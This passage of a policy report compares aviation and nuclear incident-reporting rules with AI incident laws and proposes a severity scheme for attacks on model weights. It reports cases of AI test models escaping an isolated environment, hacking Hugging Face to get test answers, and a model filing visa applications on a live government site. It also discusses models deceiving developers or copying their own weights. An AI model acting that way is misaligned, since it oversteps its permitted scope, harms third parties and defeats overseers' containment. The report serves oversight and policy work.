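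NERC's rules may soon apply to some of the companies that run data centres. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for "computational loads" and to set criteria for registering the companies responsible for them, with both due by 31 December, according to Coyne. The order concerns the risks these facilities pose to the grid, so any incident reports the new standards require would probably cover a sudden change in a compute cluster's power use, but not a theft of model weights.

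## Aviation and the international nuclear event scale, where attacks are handled separately

At a US nuclear plant, an attack can trigger the same four emergency classes as an accident. Civil aviation has one set of rules and investigators for accidents and another for attacks. The international scale for rating nuclear events does not cover attacks.

### Two annexes to one treaty

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes its standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. The only objective of an investigation under *Annex 13*, which dates from 1951, is to prevent further accidents and incidents. A 1994 revision separated these investigations from any legal proceedings that assign blame, according to the amendment history in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024).

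Security comes under ICAO's *Annex 17* (2022), which the agency's council first adopted in March 1974, after several years of frequent hijackings. It deals with "acts of unlawful interference", meaning acts or attempted acts that endanger civil aviation. ICAO's training slides for accident investigators, *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, reproduce the definition, whose examples include hijacking, destroying an aircraft in service, forcing a way into an airport, and giving false information that puts a flight at risk. Because attempts count, trying to bring a bomb aboard qualifies even if guards find it at check-in and no aircraft is damaged.

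The two systems also treat information differently. Accident investigators are expected to publish a final report so that other airlines and manufacturers can learn from it, while ICAO restricts access to its detailed security manual.

### When investigators suspect a deliberate act

An attack that brings down an aircraft comes under both annexes. In December 1975, ICAO's council added a rule to connect them. If accident investigators learn or suspect that an act of unlawful interference was involved, the investigator in charge must immediately arrange for the security authorities of the countries concerned to be informed.

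According to ICAO's slides, investigators should report a suspected act even if it didn't cause the accident. They should still report a smuggled gun found in the wreckage of an aircraft that crashed in fog. Countries write this duty into their own law and can add to it. South Africa's *Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011*, for example, also require the investigator to inform the police.

The rule sets no deadline in minutes or hours. In a fictional exercise in the slides, an investigator has up to an hour to assess the act, and four more steps, including the chief investigator's approval of a letter, can take half an hour each. The "immediate" warning could therefore take three hours, whereas a US nuclear plant has 15 minutes to report an armed attack. Crash investigators have less need to hurry because the danger to that flight has usually passed when they start work, but other flights may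 still be in danger. On 11 September 2001, the first and last crashes were less than 80 minutes apart.

Under ICAO's guidance, accident investigators should continue their work after the warning, in parallel with any judicial investigation. They should also cooperate with the judicial authorities and complete a final report.

### The "security related" code

Accident databases need a way to record attacks, no matter who investigates them. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013) provides shared codes for accidents and incidents. It comes from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US government and industry leaders. One code, SEC ("security related"), covers criminal or security acts, such as hijacking, sabotage, suicide and acts of war, that result in an accident or incident.

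The team acknowledged that some organisations do not regard such events as accidents. It included them because they kill people and damage aircraft, as accidents do, and it limited the category's use to prevention.

An event can have several codes. If a saboteur damages an engine and the crew then loses control of the aircraft, an analyst can code the event as both sabotage and loss of control. This keeps it in the loss-of-control statistics, where it may help people who train pilots.

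However, some codes depend on intent. Analysts use "controlled flight into terrain" when a crew accidentally flies a working aircraft into a mountain, but they must use SEC when a pilot does so deliberately. An intent test is easier to apply here than in a nuclear plant's reporting rules, because analysts can correct the code once investigators have established what happened. Events whose cause is unknown have a separate code.

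The SEC code records only attacks that lead to an accident or incident. A plot that police stop before anyone reaches the airport may matter a great deal to security officials but leave no entry in the safety data.

### September 2001: a criminal investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally investigates US air accidents. Under a law passed in 2000, it must give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. The NTSB can continue its own investigation.

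After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the FBI led the investigation and the NTSB provided technical help. NTSB specialists worked on the recovered flight recorders and reconstructed the paths of the four aircraft. The FBI controlled the resulting material, and the NTSB issued no accident report.

The FBI could search homes, trace money and question witnesses in many countries, all of which this case required. It published the names and photographs of the 19 hijackers within weeks. An accident investigator could have established how the aircraft flew but not who had paid for the hijackers' flying lessons.

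A criminal investigation is a poor way to find out why a system failed to prevent a crime, especially if the people running it broke no laws. Before the 9/11 attacks, airline crews were trained to cooperate with hijackers, who were expected to want to land and negotiate. The procedures for getting help from military aircraft were designed for hijackings that unfolded more slowly. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up in late 2002, gave the fullest public account of these weaknesses in its July 2004 report.

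It is hard to say how much the lack of an NTSB report hurt aviation safety. The aircraft had no defect to find, and some changes did not have to wait for a report, such as the reinforced cockpit doors that US regulators required airlines to fit by April 2003. But the country needed a special commission to do work that a permanent agency does routinely after an accident.

### Germanwings flight 9525: a safety investigation

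On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. After the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and did not respond to calls or to banging on the door.

Two days later, a prosecutor in Marseille said the co-pilot appeared to have crashed the aircraft on purpose. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, still continued its safety investigation alongside the criminal one and published its final report in March 2016.

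The flight data showed that the co-pilot had briefly selected the same altitude several times on the outbound flight that morning, again while the captain was out of the cockpit. The BEA then examined how he had been able to fly in his condition. He had suffered from depression in 2008 and 2009, and aviation doctors had certified him fit to fly after he recovered. His symptoms returned in late 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital, but none of the doctors treating him alerted the aviation authorities.

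The BEA identified several reasons why the warning signs did not reach anyone who could stop the co-pilot from flying. He could have lost his licence and his income if he had reported his illness, and German rules did not make clear when a doctor could break confidentiality to protect the public. The agency recommended clearer rules for doctors, better support for pilots with mental health problems, and ways to reduce the financial cost of losing a licence. The EU later required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before the pilots start flying for them, and to give pilots access to a support programme.

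The investigation also examined how a security measure contributed to the deaths. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 2001 to stop attackers, and in this case the door prevented the captain from getting back in. Security officials focused on hijackers might have given that risk little weight. The BEA did not recommend a weaker door, because the threat from outside the cockpit remained.

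The safety investigators could not reach a clear psychiatric diagnosis because the co-pilot's relatives and private doctors exercised their right not to speak to them. The BEA had no role in deciding whether anyone else was criminally responsible. Prosecutors in Düsseldorf considered that question and closed their case in January 2017 without charging anyone.

The two cases differ too much for a fair comparison of the two approaches. In 2001 there was a conspiracy to uncover and a danger of further attacks, while the Germanwings co-pilot had acted alone and was dead. Still, the Germanwings investigators found practical ways to reduce the risk of another deliberate crash, which is a good reason to continue a safety investigation after finding that the act was intentional.

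### When the safety investigation stops

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes cases where states ended safety investigations without issuing a final report because the accident involved unlawful interference. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also lists unlawful interference and national security among the common reasons for late or missing reports, although it finds that parallel criminal or judicial proceedings cause delays most often.

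On 27 March 2026, ICAO's council amended Annex 13 in response. According to the Commission's account of the draft, a new note clarifies that states must complete the safety investigation whether or not an unlawful act was involved. The council also clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The previous text referred to "available" evidence, which the Commission thought authorities could misread as permission to withhold sensitive data.

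A government may also have a conflict of interest. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, even if its own forces may have shot the aircraft down. New guidance encourages such a country to hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or to invite ICAO or other countries to observe. The guidance is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse. The amendment does not apply until 23 November 2028.

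### Cyber incidents under Part-IS

A cyberattack on an airline can be both a security and a safety problem. The EU deals with this overlap in its Part-IS (information security) rules, which have applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since 16 October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others since 22 February 2026.

These organisations must report any information security incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They must notify their aviation authority as soon as they know of the problem and send a report within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. In a follow-up report, they explain what they have done to recover and prevent a repeat. If the problem affects an aircraft's design, they must also tell the company responsible for that design.

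Whether an airline must report an incident under Part-IS depends on the possible effect on flight safety, much as the US nuclear cyber rule depends on the effect on a plant's protected functions. An airline must report that an intruder has altered the data it uses to calculate take-off speeds, even if staff notice before any flight uses the wrong figures. Part-IS would not normally require a report about the theft of passengers' credit card details, though data protection law might.

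Part-IS connects these reports to the EU's ordinary system for reporting safety occurrences, such as engine failures and near collisions. An organisation's system for cyber reports must comply with the regulation on occurrence reporting where that regulation applies. The regulation also sets a 72-hour limit and protects people who report honest mistakes, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. An engineer who sees strange data on a maintenance computer can therefore report it without first working out whether a hacker or a software fault caused it.

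The 72-hour limit is long compared with the one to eight hours within which US nuclear plants must telephone the NRC about cyberattacks and warning signs. Organisations must notify the authority as soon as they know of the problem, which should bring some warnings earlier, but one that wants to delay has more room to do so than under a fixed one-hour limit.

Physical security has its own reporting system. ICAO's guidance on security reports defines a "security occurrence" broadly enough to include the discovery of a weakness that nobody has exploited. IATA's *Security Occurrence Analysis (SeOA) and Security Incident Reporting (SeIR)* (2026), a position paper from the airlines' trade association, suggests triggers for a "serious security incident". It draws them from an ICAO list published in 2022, a 2026 EU regulation and the treaties that define offences against aviation. The same act of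 sabotage may therefore have a SEC code in the safety database and a different label in the security one. Analysts counting such acts need a way to match the two records.

### A nuclear scale that leaves out malicious acts

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is used to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. Experts brought together by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is a Level 4. Three Mile Island was a Level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident was a Level 7.

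The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and the weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of protection against an accident. An event can therefore receive a rating even if nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped.

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) limits the scale to the safety aspects of civil events. The scale is not intended for security-related events or malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation, but the manual does apply it to the theft of radioactive sources. An event can therefore be rated if a thief takes a source for its scrap value and unknowingly exposes his family, whereas hiding the same source under a colleague's chair to injure him falls outside the scale's intended use, even if the doses are identical.

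The manual's section on scope gives no reason for the exclusion. One likely reason is that parts of the method would not work for attacks. To rate a weakness at an operating reactor, for example, officials consider how often the type of event that tests the plant's defences is expected to occur. Engineers can estimate this for a loss of outside power, but an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait until a defence is weak. A published rating could also help the attacker.

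Excluding attacks from INES matters less than excluding them from the US emergency classes would, because INES is not meant for deciding what to do in an emergency. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) explains that officials rate events afterwards, whereas emergency workers have to act before the full consequences are known. Countries use the scale voluntarily, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page. The NRC does not require US plants to use it, though it has agreed to send the IAEA ratings for certain events.

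The public can still lack a familiar measure of an attack's severity. In February 2025, a drone hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. The plant's operator, ChNPP, reported holes of about 15 square metres in the outer cladding and lesser damage across up to 200 square metres in *Information on the status of the emergency situation elimination* (2025). The damage violated the structure's safety limits, but the operator detected no radioactive release above set limits. After a visit that November, the IAEA concluded that the strike had compromised nuclear safety, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl* (2026).

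If a storm had torn the same holes, officials could have rated the event as a loss of defence in depth. A drone strike is also a security-related event, and the manual doesn't make clear whether they should rate the damage or exclude it because an attack caused it. The operator's update gave radiation readings and their reference levels, but no INES level. The highest reading was less than a third of its reference level, which was reassuring about radiation but didn't show how much protection the shelter had lost.

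### Arguments for and against separate tracks

The main argument for separation is that people speak more freely when they do not expect punishment. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt may admit it to a safety investigator but ask for a lawyer if a detective is present. Annex 13 restricts the disclosure of witness statements and cockpit recordings. According to a note in the annex, people may stop giving such information to investigators if it is used in disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

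Separation can also protect a prosecution. Police need to show a court who handled each piece of evidence, and they may want to keep secret any details that only the attacker would know. Safety investigators want to take broken parts to a laboratory and warn other airlines quickly. Sometimes these aims conflict, for example when a test would destroy the only sample of a suspected explosive. The two teams then have to agree on who tests it and how, so they cannot work completely separately.

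Events are hardest to handle when their cause is unclear. When TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI suspected a bomb or a missile. It investigated for 16 months alongside the NTSB and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely after a short circuit. If the safety investigators had handed the case to the FBI as soon as anyone suspected an attack, the danger in other aircraft's fuel tanks might have gone unnoticed for longer.

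Safety investigators who expect a mechanical fault may make the opposite mistake and overlook sabotage. Their duty to alert the security authorities helps only if they suspect sabotage. A single classification scheme could send every serious event to both safety and security staff from the start, so that a warning would not depend on one investigator's suspicion, but someone would still have to recognise the signs.

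That would do harm if people came to see every safety report as a possible police matter. A compromise is to give both groups basic facts at the same time, such as the time, place and equipment affected, while keeping witness statements with the safety investigators unless a court orders their release. The security staff could then look for similar events elsewhere without knowing which mechanic had admitted to a mistake.

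## How AI incident rules treat attacks on developers

Aviation has separate rules for accidents and attacks, but the newer rules for AI developers put both in one list, along with misbehaviour by the models. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report any "critical safety incident", and the EU's code of practice has its own categories. All four mention the theft of model weights, but the state laws count a theft only if it leads to injury or death.

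### California's four categories

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A less compute-intensive model falls outside the reporting duty however capable it is, although the state encourages voluntary reports. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

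1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception does not count.

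A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

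The second category therefore mostly excludes ordinary theft. Weights might be worth several billion dollars, but a thief who copies them is not a model evading control, and copying leaves the developer's originals intact. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage either. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would come closer to the definition, though the harm would still have to be very large.

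Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to a "critical safety incident", so, read literally, it does not cover a developer that learns a terrorist group has stolen its weights and is planning an attack, because nobody has yet been hurt.

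The injury condition can also delay a report by months. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March and the developer notices within a day. In November, criminals use the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the connection in January. Only then has it discovered an incident that the law covers, so it has until late January or early February to report a theft it has known about for ten months. It may never learn of the connection, since the stolen copy is running on other hardware.

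The condition was a political compromise. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

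### New York and Illinois

By contrast, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release as safety incidents. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted wording closer to California's. Legislators accepted much of it but won a shorter deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four categories as SB 53, as does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier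 AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | A finding that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
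| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

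The penalties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller ones also have to report.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, which gives developers less room to delay than grid operators have under CIP-008. But a developer that is certain of a theft and has no reason to think anyone was hurt does not have to report it in any of the three states.

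A developer's report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Unlike grid operators, developers do not have to report the method of attack or how far the attacker got. The states can pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws set up no procedure for warning other developers. By contrast, the NRC wanted calls within 15 minutes mainly so that it could warn other licensees.

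### The EU Code and the model's "involvement"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Its deadlines, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, depend on the result of the incident:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
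| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies therefore have less time to report a theft of weights than a death. Under the Code's glossary, exfiltration includes an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. An intruder opening the files could therefore count as exfiltration even if staff cannot prove that the intruder copied them. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

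However, the deadlines apply only if the "involvement" of the company's model led to the result, directly or indirectly. This condition makes sense when a model breaks into another company's network, but it fits ordinary theft poorly. If a thief bribes an engineer to copy the weights, nothing the model did led to the breach, so on a strict reading the company would not have to report it.

The strict reading is probably wrong, because it would make the glossary's reference to unauthorised actors almost pointless. The Code also asks companies to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the Code seems designed mainly for misbehaving models. For example, the full report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, and in the bribery case there are none.

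The Code also gives priority to the definitions in the AI Act. The Act defines a "serious incident" by harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and does not list security breaches. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no known victim is not a serious incident, despite the five-day entry. The Commission could remove both doubts by stating in guidance that any unauthorised access to a covered model's weights is reportable.

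The start of the five-day deadline is less clear than the table suggests. A company must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to a breach. But the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of that involvement. If staff find an intruder on 1 June and confirm on 20 June that he reached the weights, the company might claim that it has until 25 June.

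Under the AI Act's timetable, the reporting duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that does not sign the Code must still report incidents and show by other means that it complies.

### Federal rules and proposals in the United States

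The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is more general. It gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a significant cyber incident to CISA after they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

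The proposed rule covers a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems. It does not mention model weights, but a theft of weights could meet that test even if nobody was injured. The rule would apply to larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover the main AI developers.

A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026 deals with attacks on developers more directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report unauthorised access to weights, theft, or an attempted theft that they reasonably think had a "credible prospect" of success. The seven days would start when the developer knew or reasonably believed the event had occurred. Reports would name any known or suspected attacker, the route of the attack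 and the safeguards that failed.

The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck or some other outside circumstance prevented serious harm. If the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, the event is not a near miss, although it could still count as an attempted theft. This keeps the number of reports down, but some serious attacks would go unreported because the safeguards stopped them.

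To encourage candour, the bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

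### The rules applied to three events

Three hypothetical events show where the rules differ. In the first, an outsider copies the weights of a finished frontier model, and nobody is hurt. In the second, an intruder enters the developer's network, but staff remove him before he reaches the weights. In the third, an attacker tampers with the code for a training run, and the developer discards several weeks of work.

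| Event | Three state laws | EU Code | CIRCIA proposal | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied, no injury | No report | 5 days, if the theft counts as the model's "involvement" | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Failed intrusion | No report | No separate report | No report, unless the intrusion did substantial damage | 7 days, if the theft had a credible prospect of success |
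| Sabotaged training run | No report | Probably no report, unless a model helped to cause it | 72 hours, if the damage is substantial | 7 days, if the attacker accessed or materially compromised the weights |

The EU Code calls a failed intrusion a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Companies report data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a campaign of failed attacks alone would not reach the AI Office by this route.

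The AI-specific rules handle sabotage worst. Tampering with training code changes the weights, so it might count as unauthorised modification under the state laws, but the injury condition still applies. It is also unclear whether an unfinished model is a frontier model, because the developer may not yet have used 10^26 operations if the attacker strikes early in the run.

A patient saboteur might want the developer to finish the run and release a model with a hidden flaw. If the flaw later injured someone, the state laws would require a report, but by then the model might have reached millions of people. An earlier warning could have led other developers to check their own training code for similar tampering.

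An attack on the buildings or power supply of a compute cluster would be even harder to classify, because CIRCIA deals with cyber incidents and the AI rules deal with models and weights. None of the four columns clearly covers arson at a data centre during a training run.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. It said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

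OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had turned off some safeguards and placed the models in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to obtain answers to the test, though nobody appears to have told them to attack a real company. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

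The incident was an attack on Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was closer to an accident, because the company had failed to contain its own test and no human adversary was behind it. Between the two companies' disclosures, the public record showed an unidentified attacker using a capable AI agent, so other companies had reason to fear they might be next.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the state laws required OpenAI to report. Of the three, only California's was in force. Three of its four categories require harm that had not occurred, which left the category for deceptive models. Arnold and Llerena found each of its conditions open to dispute:

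- **Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to complete the task. Public accounts did not show whether they had hidden what they were doing.
- **The exception for tests.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, and there was no sign that it had meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The exception therefore arguably did not apply.
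- **Catastrophic risk.** The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was hard to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the last condition is less one-sided than it looks. But California officials said the incident fell below the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

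The models plainly caused the breach, so the EU Code's involvement condition, which is awkward to apply to ordinary theft, fits this case well. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report.

OpenAI also told the public voluntarily, so the incident became known despite the gap in California's law, though the gap still affected how much outsiders could learn. Arnold and Llerena list unanswered questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed and whether similar incidents had happened before. Even if California had required a report, a brief summary would have been enough.

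### Wider reporting and the case for narrow triggers

Arnold and Llerena argue that the current laws require developers to draw conclusions too early. A developer may need to investigate to establish whether a model deceived it or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, yet its duty to report depends on the answers. The NRC faced a similar problem with malevolent intent and removed it as a test for reporting.

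They propose that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm. More generally, they want reporting to depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security could qualify. Agencies would have limited powers to revise the categories as they learned more and to investigate serious events.

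To limit the burden, a developer dealing with an urgent incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, some of them anonymised and combined. Arnold and Llerena also want states to tell federal agencies, allied governments and vulnerable companies what they learn, because a state office may have neither the expertise nor the authority to act on it.

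A test based on what would change people's understanding is flexible, but it would be hard for staff to apply in the middle of the night. Agencies would have to turn the test into a list of observable events, like those in the nuclear rules, before developers could rely on it.

There are also good reasons to keep some triggers narrow. An injury is usually easier to establish than deception or loss of control. Wider triggers could bring in many of the trivial reports that grid companies warned FERC about. The reports are also sensitive, since a collection of them would show an attacker how others had broken into several AI companies. Arnold and Llerena accept part of this argument, and would keep the narrow categories for duties that demand more of developers and use wider ones where reporting takes little effort.

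The case for a narrow reporting trigger is weak for confirmed theft of model weights. Such thefts should be rare and are fairly easy to define, and removing the injury condition would add few reports. The case is stronger for failed intrusions, where a legislature has to choose between a very large number of reports and the near absence of reports that followed when grid operators set their own thresholds.

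### New demands after the breach

The breach soon prompted more proposals in Congress. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down dangerous models and would require them to report incidents. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text dates from the same week, would also require incident reporting.

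In October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. A few days later, it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

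"Immediately" is a stricter deadline than any in the state laws, but developers also need to know which events it covers and whom to call. The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

### What developers have published

Developers could classify attacks in more detail than the law requires, but by November 2025 few had done so publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

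Some developers had made narrower commitments. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second security level, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a capability threshold that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, so neither covers an attack on the company.

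Companies may have more detailed schemes in private. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The Chinese developer Z.ai described an emergency plan with a defined trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Without seeing the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether either company would treat a failed attempt to steal model weights as a serious event.

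Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information about threats that involve unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. The agreement covers attacks whether or not anyone is hurt, so it is wider than the state laws. It was unclear how much the members had used it.

SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It does not require severity levels for attacks, and a developer can adopt the law's own definition, including its injury condition. Developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because all three states can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A company could be fined for reporting a serious intrusion on the second day if it had promised to report all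 of them within a day, but not if it had made no promise.

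## A classification scheme for attacks on model weights and compute clusters

Laws on AI incidents specify which events developers must report, but none sorts attacks by severity. The scheme below is an original illustration of how that could work, and no regulator or company uses it. Most of its parts come from US nuclear rules. Staff classify an event by what they can observe, without needing to establish a motive, and the level depends mainly on how close an attacker gets to the weights. Staff can later retract a mistaken report without penalty.

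### Drawing the zones

A nuclear plant declares a higher emergency class as attackers cross from one zone into the next. An AI developer can define similar zones on its network and around its buildings.

| Nuclear zone | On the network | At the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-controlled area | Corporate network: email, laptops and office software | The grounds |
| Protected area | Research cluster: the machines and accounts that run training and experiments, with their code and data | Machine halls, power supply and cooling |
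| Vital area | Weight systems: any machine that holds model weights, and the keys that unlock them | The racks that hold those machines |

Weight systems need a broad definition because weights don't stay in one place. During a training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Once the model is in use, servers in several data centres may load the finished weights into memory to answer users. Every machine that holds a checkpoint or the finished weights counts as a weight system, including rented machines in another company's building. Part of the research cluster therefore joins the inner zone during a large run, and staff have to move the zone's boundary when the run starts and ends.

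A developer could reduce its number of reports by making the inner zone too small, much as grid operators could set a high threshold for what counts as an attempted attack. An outside body would have to approve the map of the zones.

### The four levels

In the table, "unauthorised" access is any access that matches no approved task, even if the person has a valid password. Any one of a level's triggers is enough to reach that level.

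| Level | Triggers | First call | Recipients | Log rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone steals a working login to the corporate network; a targeted campaign against staff or systems lasts seven days; someone threatens a particular site; an employee tries to open weight systems without approval | 24 hours | Other developers, through a sharing body | Make an entry within 24 hours and compare it with the past year's |
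| 2 | Unauthorised access to the research cluster; a model gets past the network limits that its developer set; monitoring of weight systems fails and staff do not block outgoing traffic within ten minutes | 4 hours | Also a government duty desk, the cloud provider and the owners of any exposed keys or data | Also preserve all access records for the cluster |
| 3 | Unauthorised access to weight systems or to a working key for them; a change to training code, training data or weights with no record of approval | 1 hour | Also the FBI | Also compare the stored weights with a trusted copy and record the result |
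| 4 | Weights are leaving or have left, or someone has opened them and staff cannot rule out a copy; staff cannot lock an attacker out of weight systems; a tampered model is in public use; a weapon, explosive, vehicle or aircraft hits a building that houses a cluster | 15 minutes | As for Level 3, but the local police first if the attack is physical | Also keep a running record of every action, and leave the entry open while a stolen copy may exist |

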